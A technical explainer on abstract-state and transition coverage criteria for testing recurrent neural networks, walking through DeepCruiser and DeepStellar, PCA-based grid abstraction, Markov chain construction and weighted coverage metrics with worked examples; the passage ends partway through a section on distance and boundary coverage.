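# Abstract-state and transition coverage for recurrent neural networks

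## Recurrent networks, hidden states and test coverage

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state lets earlier elements affect how the network processes later ones, which makes such networks suited to speech, text and video. Abstract-state and transition coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises such a network. The tester divides the space of hidden states into a finite number of regions, then runs the training data through the network to record which regions the hidden state visits and in what order. The score is the share of those visited regions, or of the recorded transitions between them, that the test inputs also cover.

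Test coverage comes from software engineering, where programmers have long graded a test suite by how much of a program it runs. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) applied it to recurrent networks in *DeepCruiser*. Recurrent networks then dominated industrial work on audio and language, but transformers have since replaced them in much of that work.

### The recurrent update and the trace

Let the input be a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on: slices of audio, words, or rows of pixels. The hidden state starts at zero, s₀ = 0. At every step the network applies the same function f to the current hidden state and the current element:

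(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the output at step i, such as a score for each letter that might come next in a transcript, and sᵢ₊₁ is the hidden state passed to the next step. The weights inside f are fixed after training, so only the element and the hidden state differ from one step to the next.

Running one input through the network produces a sequence of hidden states, called the trace of that input. In *DeepStellar*, the 2019 successor to DeepCruiser, Du, Xie and colleagues plot the traces of two spoken sentences, "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature", and the traces differ clearly in their later parts. Each hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, so two traces will almost never share exactly the same state after the start. Counting distinct hidden states would therefore be little more than counting the steps in the test set,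 so the method groups nearby hidden states into regions before counting.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, tends to vanish or explode on its way back through many steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks ease the problem with gates, vectors of values between 0 and 1 that scale how much old information stays and how much new information enters. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, a cell state c and an output h. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

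cₜ = fₜ ∗ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∗ tanh(W · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)

hₜ = oₜ ∗ tanh(cₜ)

where fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are the forget, input and output gates (this fₜ has nothing to do with the function f above). A GRU has gates of a similar design and only one vector to carry.

Du and colleagues record one "state vector" per step, with 128 numbers for their small image classifiers and 2,048 or 4,096 for their speech recognisers. They do not specify whether, for an LSTM, this vector is h or c. In the image classifier, at least, it cannot be both. That model has 81,674 parameters, exactly the number in an LSTM with 128 units that takes 28 pixels at a time and feeds a ten-way output layer. In an LSTM of that size, h and c have 128 numbers each, so the recorded vector can hold only one of them.

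### Coverage in ordinary software testing

Testers cannot try every input to any but the smallest programs, so they measure coverage, the share of a program's parts that the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the statements. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision to go each way at least once. For example, if a bank program has the rule "if the balance is negative, add a fee", a test with one overdrawn account runs every statement in the rule but does not test what happens to an account in credit. Path coverage is stricter still because it counts whole routes through the program, and the number of routes grows very fast with the number of decisions.

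Testers also describe some programs as finite-state machines, with a list of states and the permitted moves between them. Suppose a ticket machine can be idle, waiting for payment or printing. One ordinary purchase visits all three states but does not include the move from waiting back to idle when a customer cancels. A test suite containing only that purchase would have full state coverage and still miss a fault in that move. State and transition coverage for recurrent networks follows this pattern closely, but a trained network has no list of states written by a designer, so the tester has to construct the states from the network's hidden states.

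An adequacy criterion is a coverage rule that sets what a test suite must reach to count as sufficient. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) start from Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition of a coverage criterion as a rule, or set of rules, that imposes test requirements completely and unambiguously. They argue that such a rule must satisfy three conditions: adding a test never lowers the score, the order of the tests does not affect the score, and the score has a known maximum, because without one testers cannot tell when to stop.

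A criterion can easily violate these conditions. Kim and colleagues criticize one based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in some neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests. The state and transition criteria avoid this problem because they count visited items in a fixed, finite list, and adding tests can't lower that count.

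A low coverage score is firm evidence that no test has touched some parts of the program. A high score is weaker evidence, because a statement that runs correctly under test can still go wrong on another input. Huang and colleagues therefore treat high coverage only as a sign that undetected defects are less likely. They add that a coverage measure for networks need not correlate strongly with any one kind of failure, because its purpose is to produce varied and natural tests.

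Coverage scores can also guide the generation of new tests, with inputs that raise the score used as starting points for further ones. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes this use in a survey of 89 papers. The approach assumes that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. That assumption has to be tested for each criterion, and experience with the earliest criterion for neural networks is not encouraging.

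### Neuron coverage, and why unrolling serves poorly

Statement and branch coverage reveal little about a neural network because its logic lies in its weights, not in the control flow of its code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the fraction of neurons activated, meaning that their output exceeds a threshold, on at least one test input. In their worked example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, for a coverage of 0.625. Many refinements followed, as did doubts. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites an earlier study in which pursuing neuron coverage led to fewer test inputs being found. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tried a range of such criteria on transformer language models. Erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones, although the criteria tracked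 the diversity of a test set in most configurations.

To apply neuron coverage to a recurrent network, one can first unroll the loop into a copy of the network for each step, with each copy passing its hidden state to the next. The unrolled network then looks like a feed-forward one, in which data pass once from the first layer to the last. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing the networks of self-driving cars, does this and counts each neuron in each unrolled layer separately.

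The first difficulty is that inputs vary in length. A hidden state of 128 numbers gives 1,280 neurons over ten steps and 6,400 over fifty, so the total used to measure coverage changes with the length of the input. Du and colleagues raised this objection in DeepCruiser. They later noted that DeepTest unrolls the network to a fixed number of steps, but this fixes the total only for inputs that fit the chosen length.

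The other difficulty is that the layers of an unrolled network have no fixed roles. In a feed-forward image network, the early layers detect edges and the deeper ones detect whole objects, whatever the image. Layer 7 of an unrolled network is the seventh application of the same function f, and what it processes depends on the input at that step. Adding half a second of silence to the start of a recording moves every sound in it to a later layer. This changes which neurons are covered, even though the speech is the same and the network quite possibly treats it the same way. Very long sequences also make the unrolled network too large to analyse easily.

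Experiments support the objections, though not clearly. One of the driving models that Tian and colleagues tested combines a convolutional network, which extracts features from camera images, with an LSTM, which turns the features of 100 successive images into a steering angle. Rotating an image raised the median neuron coverage of the convolutional part by 134%, but that of the LSTM by only 0.39%. Tian and colleagues suggest that a single transformation has little effect on the LSTM because it keeps states from earlier inputs, but they did not investigate further.

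Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, had the opposite problem, with coverage reaching its maximum too quickly. They treated the hidden state of each cell as the output of one neuron, so a two-layer language model with ten steps had a total of 20 neurons, and at most four inputs were enough to cover them all. This is partly because their way of counting reduces a whole vector to a single neuron. Still, a score that is full after four inputs is as useless for guiding tests as one that hardly moves.

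Abstract states avoid the objections about length and role because they do not depend on the step number. A hidden state belongs to the same region whether it occurs at step 3 or step 300, and the number of regions does not grow with input length.

### Seeds, mutants and failed tests

Much of the evidence about these criteria comes from generated tests. Generation starts from an existing input, called a seed, which is usually one the network handles correctly. A mutant is an altered copy of a seed. To avoid paying someone to label each mutant, testers use metamorphic transformations, which preserve the meaning of the input and so should leave the right answer unchanged. Examples include adding background noise to a recording, slightly changing its pitch, or changing the brightness of a photograph. The test fails if the network answers the seed correctly but gives a different answer for the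 mutant.

This works only if the transformation preserves the meaning. Tian and colleagues point out that a 30-degree rotation may change the correct steering angle. Du and colleagues acknowledge in DeepCruiser that heavy distortion can leave a recording that people cannot understand either, in which case a speech recogniser's failure on it is not a defect.

An adversarial sample is an input that the network gets wrong even though it differs from a correctly handled one by a change too slight to matter to a person. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues use the term for two kinds of input. Some come from attack programs, which search for a small change that causes an error. Others are mutants, made by randomly chosen transformations, that the network happened to get wrong. Counts of the two are not directly comparable because they arise so differently.

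For a classifier of handwritten digits, failure is a yes-or-no matter. A transcript can be wrong by degrees, and the usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

If a recogniser turns "this book is about science" into "this book is a bout science", it has substituted one word and inserted another, so its WER is 2/5, or 40%, although a reader might see only one mistake. DeepCruiser counts a mutant as a failed test when its WER or character error rate exceeds a threshold. Some tolerance makes sense because the recogniser under test had a WER of 11% even on a standard set of clean recordings, but the number of failures then depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

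### The papers in order

*DeepCruiser* appeared in December 2018. Its authors were Xiaoning Du, Xiaofei Xie, Yi Li, Lei Ma, Jianjun Zhao and Yang Liu, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Harbin Institute of Technology and Kyushu University. They wanted to automate the search for defects in speech recognisers, using coverage criteria designed for recurrent networks, and they describe their criteria as the first of this kind. They modelled the network as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each transition depends on the current abstract state and the input. They defined five criteria but evaluated only basic state coverage, on a single model, version 0.3.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech.

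The same six researchers presented *DeepStellar* at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in August 2019. Its aim was wider, a general quantitative analysis of recurrent networks with testing as one application. They removed the inputs from the model, leaving a discrete-time Markov chain over a grid of hidden states, and replaced the two input-dependent criteria with weighted versions of state and transition coverage. They also added a measure of similarity between traces for detecting adversarial samples while a system is running. They studied four networks, two for speech and two for handwritten digits.

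In 2019, Huang and colleagues (with a tool called testRNN) and Guo and colleagues (with RNN-Test) defined criteria directly on the network's components, such as LSTM gates and cell states, without building an abstract model.

Later in 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues published a short paper at the ASE conference on the DeepStellar software itself, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*. It describes a command line and a programming interface that let others build abstract models and write their own analyses. Its coverage figures and counts of adversarial samples are the same as those in the ESEC/FSE paper, so they are not a second confirmation of the results.

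## Building the abstract model from training data

In DeepStellar, the tester builds an abstract model made up of abstract states and transitions. The tester first records the hidden states that the training data produce, then reduces each long vector to a few coordinates, lays a regular grid over those coordinates, and counts the moves between cells. Every coverage score depends on how the tester built this model.

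### Profiling

Profiling means running training inputs through the trained network and saving the hidden state after every element. Du and colleagues use training data because they expect it to best reflect what the network has learned. They profiled two versions of Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on the 193,284 recordings in the Common Voice training set, and two small classifiers on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

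Saving the vectors takes little programming. DeepStellar's online *tool demo* recommends an option in the Keras library that makes a recurrent layer return its vector at every step instead of only at the last. For an LSTM, this option returns the output h but not the cell state c. The vector recorded for the LSTM digit classifier is therefore probably h, although the network's next step also depends on c.

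Storing the hidden states is harder. For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues profiled a random 20% of the training data to save computation, and still collected about 44 million hidden states of 2,048 numbers each from a single recogniser. That is about 90 billion 64-bit numbers, or 720 gigabytes. The digit classifiers produced far less data, with 1.68 million vectors of 128 numbers each.

The two papers describe the sampling differently. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues profiled every Common Voice recording and used a random 20% of the resulting vectors only for fitting the dimensionality reduction. Yet both papers report 3,291 abstract states for the same recogniser on the same grid. Different samples would be unlikely to produce the same count, so both counts may come from a single profiling run. On a coarser grid, the papers report 553 and 533 states, which looks like a misprint in one of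 them.

The profiling data also determines which states later count as visited. DeepSpeech 0.3.0 was trained on telephone conversations (Fisher and Switchboard), audiobook readings (LibriSpeech), and an early snapshot of Common Voice. A profile built from Common Voice alone contains no telephone conversations, so hidden states that the network often reached while training on them can count as unvisited.

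Du and colleagues do not mention removing training inputs that the network gets wrong. The LSTM digit classifier is 99.69% accurate on its training set, so the traces of about 186 misclassified images enter the abstract model with all the others. The training region, meaning the set of abstract states that profiling visits, therefore reflects inputs the network was trained on but does not necessarily handle correctly.

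### From long vectors to a grid

A grid on all 2,048 axes of a hidden state would be useless, since even two intervals per axis would give 2²⁰⁴⁸ cells. DeepStellar therefore starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding better axes for a cloud of points. The first new axis points in the direction in which the points vary most. The second points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the first k axes turns a hidden state s into a vector z of k coordinates:

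z = Wᵀ(s − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the hidden states and the k columns of W are the chosen axes. Du and colleagues tried two, three and six axes. With three axes, the 44 million hidden states shrink from 720 gigabytes to about one gigabyte. The tester fits the axes once and uses them for all later inputs, including the test set.

Next, the tester finds the smallest and largest values on each axis, lb and ub, and cuts the range between them into m equal intervals. Interval number i, counting from 0 to m − 1, is

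[lb + i · (ub − lb)/m, lb + (i + 1) · (ub − lb)/m]

Suppose the values on one axis run from −4 to 6 and m is 5. Each interval is then 2 wide, and a value of 1.3 falls in interval 2, which runs from 0 to 2. A program can compute the number directly as

i = ⌊m · (z − lb)/(ub − lb)⌋

where z is now the value on that one axis and the brackets mean rounding down. For 1.3 this gives ⌊5 × 5.3/10⌋ = ⌊2.65⌋ = 2. Doing the same on every axis gives k interval numbers, which together name a cell. All hidden states that fall in the same cell form one abstract state.

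The pair (k, m) is the configuration of the grid. Configuration (3, 10) has 10³ = 1,000 cells, and (6, 40) has about 4.1 billion, although a program needs to store only the cells that some trace visits. Looking up a cell takes the same few operations per axis however fine the grid is. Du and colleagues preferred intervals to clustering methods such as k-means largely because the lookup takes so little computation.

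Equal intervals take little computation, but they don't account for where the hidden states lie. Suppose nearly all values on an axis are between −1 and 1, but a single training vector reaches 9. With five intervals, each is again 2 wide, and the first contains everything except the outlier, so the axis separates almost none of the states. Interval width also varies between axes. The first principal component usually has a longer range than the third, so the same m divides the third more finely, even though it accounts for less of the variation.

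A larger uncertainty is how much information survives the reduction. The usual measure is the share of variance kept,

(λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where d is the length of the full vector and λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal axis. Du and colleagues do not report this share for any of their networks. If the variance were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, three axes would keep less than 0.1% of it. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true share must be higher, but a reader can't tell whether it is 20% or 80%.

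Even when the retained components explain a high share of the variance, PCA can discard information that affects the output. It ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, but the output layer may respond strongly to a direction with little variance. If PCA drops that direction, two hidden states that differ only along it would share a cell but could lead to different letters in a transcript. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) similarly argue in *DeepCover* that PCA with a static grid may lose patterns in the network's behaviour.

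### Values on and beyond the bounds

Du and colleagues define each interval to include both endpoints, so a value on the boundary between two intervals belongs to both. This hardly matters inside the grid, because numbers with many decimal places almost never fall exactly on a boundary. But the largest value on each axis, ub, always falls on the outer boundary, and the rounding formula gives it the index m, although the intervals are numbered only up to m − 1.

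Configuration (2, 5) has 5² = 25 cells, but Du and colleagues list 26 and 27 abstract states for the two speech recognisers and 28 for each digit classifier, without explaining the extra states. Their program may give the largest value on each axis a cell of its own, which could add two states, for a maximum of 27. If it also does this for the smallest values, it could add up to four, which would allow for 28.

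The coverage figures are consistent with the version with four. On the LSTM digit classifier, 100 ordinary test images cover 24 of the 28 states (85.7%), and adding 10,000 adversarial images covers no others. We would expect four unreachable states if each contained a single extreme training vector. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, practically no test set could score above 86% at this configuration.

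Test inputs can also produce values beyond the bounds, because the bounds come from the profiling data alone. *DeepSeer* (2023), a tool for explaining and debugging recurrent networks, uses clusters instead of intervals partly because vectors outside the intervals result in unknown states. One remedy is to move such a value to the nearest interval, but this makes an unusual hidden state look like an ordinary one. Another is to continue the grid outwards at the same spacing. On the axis from −4 to 6, a value of 7.1 would then fall in interval 5, just past the last of the original five. Du and colleagues seem to intend the second remedy, since they say that their measure of distance between cells extends beyond the bounds, but they do not specify how far the grid continues.

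### Counting transitions

An abstract transition is an ordered pair of abstract states that some trace visits in successive steps. The two can be the same abstract state if the hidden state changes but stays within its cell. The two cells need not be neighbours, because a hidden state can move a long way in one step.

A small example makes the counting concrete. Take a grid with two axes and four intervals on each, so 16 cells, and name each cell by its two interval numbers. Cell 21 is interval 2 on the first axis and interval 1 on the second. Three training inputs of three elements each produce these traces:

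- A: 00-10-11-21
- B: 00-10-11-12
- C: 00-01-11-21

All three traces start in cell 00 because the network always starts from the same zero vector. The bounds in this example are arbitrary, and interval 3 is empty on both axes. Bounds computed from these three traces would leave no empty row or column at the edge.

The traces visit six of the 16 cells: 00, 01, 10, 11, 12 and 21. They make nine moves in total, but several moves repeat, and only six are distinct. To turn these into a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one to the next, Du and colleagues estimate each probability as a share of the moves out of a state:

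Pr(ŝ, ŝ′) = (number of moves from ŝ to ŝ′)/(number of moves out of ŝ)

The hats mark abstract states. For the three traces, this gives:

| Abstract transition | Times taken | Moves out of the starting state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 → 10 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 00 → 01 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 10 → 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 → 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 → 21 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 11 → 12 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The probabilities out of each state should add up to 1, but states 12 and 21 have no outgoing transitions because every trace that reaches them ends there. One of the four states in the DeepStellar paper's illustration also has no outgoing transitions. The usual fix is to add a final state, or to give each such state a transition to itself with probability 1. Neither affects coverage as long as the list of recorded transitions excludes the added ones.

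Du and colleagues write the formula with sets of concrete transitions, which are pairs of actual hidden states, so taken literally it counts identical pairs only once. Their verbal description, a number of concrete transitions, suggests counting every occurrence, as the table does. Exact repeats should be rare in speech. But most MNIST images begin with several blank rows, so the classifier goes through the same first few hidden states for nearly all of them. Counting those moves tens of thousands of times instead of once gives quite different probabilities near the start of the trace.

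Counting transitions takes little computation. According to Du and colleagues, the time to build the abstraction depends on the number of traces, and the time to calculate the probabilities depends only on the number of abstract transitions. A program can make one pass over the traces, adding 1 to a counter at every step, and then do one division per abstract transition. In the example, that is nine additions and six divisions. Projecting a hidden state of 2,048 numbers onto three axes takes 6,144 multiplications, which is very little compared with the computation in a recogniser with 47 million weights. Most of the computation goes into running the network over the training data and handling the resulting vectors.

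### Paths that no trace took

The abstract model contains every path that profiling recorded, along with others made by joining pieces of different traces. In the example, trace C moves from 01 to 11 and trace B moves from 11 to 12, so the model contains the path 01-11-12, although no trace took it. Du and colleagues therefore call the model an over-approximation of the observed traces.

The chain also assigns probabilities to these paths, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual moves:

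| Path | Share of the training traces | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 00-10-11-21 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 00-10-11-12 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 00-01-11-21 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 00-01-11-12 | 0 | 1/9 |

The additional paths may be a useful generalisation, since the network might take 00-01-11-12 on an ordinary input that the training set lacks. It is also possible that no input can produce this path. Traces B and C reach different hidden states in cell 11, and the network may be unable to get from trace C's state to cell 12 in one step.

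Over-approximation usually has a stronger meaning in program verification, where it refers to a model that includes everything a program could do. If such a model contains no path to an error, the program has no such error. The abstract model of a recurrent network doesn't offer this guarantee, because it covers only the behaviour seen in profiling. A new input can visit a cell or make a transition that is missing from the model, and some of the coverage criteria are designed to record these cases.

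### Merging states and the Markov property

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The example violates this, because the one trace that enters 11 from 01 goes on to 21, while the two that enter from 10 split between 21 and 12. Three traces are too few to establish a pattern, but if each stood for a thousand recordings, the route into 11 would clearly matter, and the chain's probability of 2/3 for the move to 21 would be wrong for both routes.

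The full hidden states come closer to the Markov property than the cells do. The network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current input, so earlier steps can influence it only through those two. If successive inputs were independent, the sequence of full hidden states would be a Markov process. Slices of speech are not independent, but a good recogniser's hidden state presumably holds much of what the past reveals about the next sound.

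The recorded vectors already fall short of this, because saving h without c leaves out part of what an LSTM carries forward. Another complication is that the LSTM in DeepSpeech 0.1.1 reads each recording in both directions. Its vector of 4,096 numbers is presumably the forward and backward halves joined together. If so, the vector depends on later sounds as well as earlier ones. Du and colleagues do not discuss what a transition means for such a network.

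Merging hidden states into cells then discards more information. A Markov chain is lumpable if it remains a Markov chain after a given merging of its states. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) describes it as well known that merging typically disrupts the Markov property. A chain is lumpable exactly when, for any two groups of states Yᵢ and Yⱼ, the probability p(Yⱼ | x) of moving into Yⱼ is the same for every state x in Yᵢ. This is a textbook theorem by Kemeny and Snell, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates.

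The textbook's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is sunny, rainy or snowy each day. The chance of sun tomorrow is the same whether today is rainy or snowy, so merging rain and snow into "bad weather" still leaves a Markov chain.

A grid over hidden states would need the same kind of uniformity, with every hidden state in a cell having the same chance of moving to each of the other cells. This is implausible for cells made by dividing a range into equal parts. If hidden states tend to move in small steps, for instance, one near the edge of its cell is more likely to cross into the next cell than one at the centre. The theorem also concerns chains with finitely many states, whereas hidden states are continuous. *On the Rate of Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2013) gives a similar sufficient condition for the continuous case, but remarks that relatively little is known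 about that case in general.

A finer grid should help, since hidden states in a smaller cell are more alike, but it leaves fewer observed transitions to estimate each probability from. Other methods keep some of the history instead. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing large language models, combines information from neighbouring time steps before applying a grid. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) groups hidden states into clusters, then learns a probabilistic automaton with the clusters as its alphabet. The automaton's states need not match the clusters, so in principle it can distinguish two visits to the same cluster by different routes.

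Basic state and transition coverage do not depend on any of this. They use only the lists of abstract states and transitions recorded during profiling, and some training trace did move from 11 to 12, whatever happened before. The individual probabilities also describe the data correctly, since two thirds of the recorded moves out of 11 went to 21. However, multiplying them along a path to predict the network's behavior can be misleading, as with the 1/9 for a path that no trace took.

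### Including the input

The probabilities in the chain mix the network's responses with the make-up of the training data. DeepCruiser's earlier model, a Markov decision process (MDP), separates the two. In an MDP each state offers a choice of actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Usually a decision-maker picks the actions in order to earn rewards or avoid costs. Du and colleagues use the formalism without costs, and the current input element takes the place of the action. Because audio inputs are continuous as well, they group them into abstract inputs in the same way as the hidden states. For an abstract input x̂, the probability becomes

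Pr_x̂(ŝ, ŝ′) = (moves from ŝ to ŝ′ on inputs in x̂)/(moves out of ŝ on inputs in x̂)

To see the difference, suppose that the last element of traces A and C belongs to abstract input a, and the last element of trace B to abstract input b. From cell 11, the MDP then has a move to 21 with probability 1 on input a, and a move to 12 with probability 1 on input b. The 2/3 and 1/3 in the chain reflect only how often a and b occurred. More generally, the chain's probability is an average over the inputs:

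Pr(ŝ, ŝ′) = Σ P(x̂ | ŝ) · Pr_x̂(ŝ, ŝ′)

where the sum runs over all abstract inputs and P(x̂ | ŝ) is the share of moves out of ŝ that occur on x̂. If the training set contained another thousand copies of trace B, the chain would give nearly all the probability out of 11 to cell 12. The MDP would not change at all.

The same abstract input can lead from one abstract state to several others. The network is deterministic, so a given hidden state and input have exactly one successor, but an abstract state can contain many hidden states with different successors. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the robustness of recurrent networks, makes this point with a classifier of film reviews in which "the", "that" and "this" form one abstract input. Three hidden states in the same abstract state each receive one of these words. One moves to one abstract state and two move to another,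 giving probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

The MDP needs more data than the simpler model because each probability is estimated only from moves that share both a cell and an abstract input. It also needs a sensible way to group the inputs. Du and colleagues do not report how many abstract inputs DeepCruiser used. They evaluated only basic state coverage, which ignores inputs, so their experiments do not show whether the MDP is worth the extra work.

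The short paper on the DeepStellar software lists two items as future work: restoring inputs to the model and finding ways to abstract inputs from a continuous space. This suggests that continuous inputs were the obstacle. *Marble* returns to an MDP for text, where inputs are easier to group. It treats words as synonyms if their vector representations are close enough, and combines words with the same or similar synonyms into one abstract input. Du and colleagues still warn that if a group contains very different inputs, it will be hard to refine the model later so that it is accurate for each of them.

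## Coverage of states inside and outside the training region

Once the abstract model is built, a tester can run a test set through the same network, map the resulting hidden states onto the same grid, and compare the cells visited with those the training data visited. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues score the cells inside the training region separately from any outside it, because they want a test set to check the behaviour the network learned and to look for defects in behaviour the training data never produced.

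The division comes from work on feed-forward networks. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron over the training data. They called this range the neuron's major function region, and everything below or above it the corner-case region. Du and colleagues applied both names to abstract states, but a grid also detects gaps that ranges miss. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) illustrates such gaps with a monitor for unusual inputs that stores ranges of feature values as boxes. Some corners of a box contain no training vector, but an input that lands there in operation is still inside the box. On a grid, an empty corner is an unvisited cell, which counts as outside the training region even if visited cells surround it.

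### Basic state coverage

Let Ŝ_M be the set of abstract states that profiling visited and Ŝ_T the set that the test inputs T visit. Basic state coverage (BSCov) is the share of the first set that also belongs to the second:

BSCov(T, M) = |Ŝ_T ∩ Ŝ_M| / |Ŝ_M|

In the example with a four-by-four grid, the three training traces visited the cells 00, 01, 10, 11, 12 and 21. Suppose that two test inputs produce these traces:

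- D: 00-10-11-12
- E: 00-10-20-21

Together they visit five of the six cells in the training region and miss cell 01, so BSCov is 5/6, or 83%. They also visit cell 20, which no training trace reached. That cell appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so it does not affect the score.

Trace D passes through exactly the same cells as training trace B, yet it accounts for four of the five covered cells. A test gains no basic state coverage by differing from the training data, and a tester could score 100% by rerunning the training inputs. One advantage of this measure is that every cell in the denominator is known to be reachable, because some training input has reached it.

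### Weighting states by how common they are

Training inputs visit some cells far more often than others, and BSCov counts them all equally. Weighted state coverage (WSCov) gives each abstract state ŝ a weight w(ŝ):

WSCov(T, M) = Σ w(ŝ) over covered states / Σ w(ŝ) over the training region

where the covered states are those in both Ŝ_T and Ŝ_M. The training traces in the example made three visits each to 00 and 11, two each to 10 and 21, and one each to 01 and 12, for a total of 12. The test traces miss only 01, so with visits as weights WSCov is 11/12, or 92%.

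By default, Du and colleagues instead divide the number of distinct hidden states in a cell by the number of distinct hidden states overall. All three training traces start from the same zero vector, so cell 00 contains one distinct hidden state, not three. If the other nine vectors all differ, WSCov becomes 9/10. Counting only distinct states could matter more for the digit classifiers, because most images have blank rows at the top, which produce the same hidden states.

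Users can choose the weights. For instance, a tester might give more weight to states that occur in safety-critical commands. If every state has the same weight, WSCov equals BSCov.

With the default weights, almost any ordinary test set has a WSCov close to 100% on a coarse grid. On the LSTM digit classifier with configuration (3, 10), 100 ordinary test images visit 345 of the 632 abstract states, so BSCov is 54.6%. WSCov is 96.4% because a covered state has, on average, about 22 times the weight of a missed one.

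A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a test set contains N hidden states, each drawn independently from the same distribution as the training states. It misses a cell of weight w with probability (1 − w)^N, so the total weight it can expect to miss is

Σ w(1 − w)^N ≤ K/(eN)

where K is the number of cells in the training region and e is about 2.718. Common cells add little to this sum because a test set hardly ever misses them. Rare cells add little because they weigh almost nothing. The worst case is a cell with a weight of about 1/N, and even that adds less than 1/(eN). An MNIST image has 28 rows, so 100 images give 2,800 hidden states:

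| Grid | States in training region | Expected missed weight, at most | Weight actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 28 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| (3, 5) | 109 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| (3, 10) | 632 | 8.3% | 3.6% |

Successive hidden states are not really independent, so the bound is only a guide, but the published scores agree with it.

The bound is useless once the cells outnumber the hidden states in the test set. With configuration (6, 20), the training region of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has about 1.37 million cells, and 100 ordinary recordings reached a BSCov of 1.7% and a WSCov of only 22.9%.

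On a coarse grid, WSCov is a poor way to compare two reasonable test sets because both will score near the top. It is better suited to detecting a set that lacks something common in the training data. For example, if a set of digit images scored 70% where 100 random images score 99%, it might contain only ones and sevens.

### Inverted weights

Du and colleagues also tried weights that favour rarely visited states, and call this version WSCov′. Golshanrad and Faghih describe weighted state coverage in general as covering rarely visited states, which is true of WSCov′ but the opposite of the default.

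The DeepStellar paper says that the weights were inverted but does not give the formula. They could be 1 − w or 1/w, and the two differ considerably. For the test traces D and E, with weights based on visits:

| Weight of each state | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal (BSCov) | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| w (WSCov) | 11/12 = 91.7% |
| 1 − w | 49/60 = 81.7% |
| 1/w | 8/11 = 72.7% |

The published scores appear to use 1 − w, with what looks like a mistake in the denominator. With configuration (2, 5), ordinary images cover 24 of the LSTM classifier's 28 states, and the weights of these 24 states sum to almost 1. The sum of 1 − w over the covered states is therefore 24 − 1 = 23. Over the whole training region it is 28 − 1 = 27, so the score should be 23/27, or 85.2%. Du and colleagues report 14.2%, which is 23/162, and 162 is the number of abstract transitions in this model. The same arithmetic reproduces nearly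 all of their other WSCov′ figures.

WSCov′ and BSCov measure almost the same thing, so the gap between 14.2% and the BSCov of 85.7% does not show that the images miss most of the rare states. When a model has hundreds of states, nearly every w is small, so nearly every 1 − w is close to 1. On the (3, 10) grid, the correct denominator would give a WSCov′ of 54.5%, against a BSCov of 54.6%. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that WSCov′ is about as sensitive to adversarial samples as BSCov.

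Reciprocal weights, 1/w, would emphasise rare states much more, perhaps too much. A state visited once, on an odd training image, would count a thousand times as much as a state visited a thousand times.

### Distance and boundary coverage

Cell 20 has had no effect on any score so far. To take account of such cells, Du and colleagues first define a distance between abstract states. If I_d(ŝ) is the interval number of ŝ on axis d, the distance is the sum of the differences over all k axes:

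Dist(ŝ, ŝ′) = Σ |I_d(ŝ) − I_d(ŝ′)|

The distance from 20 to 10 is 1 + 0 = 1, and from 20 to 12 it is 1 + 2 = 3. A diagonal move counts as one step in each dimension it changes, so two cells that touch only at a corner are 2 apart on a two-dimensional grid and 3 apart on a three-dimensional one.

The distance of an unvisited cell from the training region is its distance to the nearest visited cell. In the example, with the first interval number down the side and the second along the top, the distances are:

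| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | visited | visited | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | visited | visited | visited | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | visited | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

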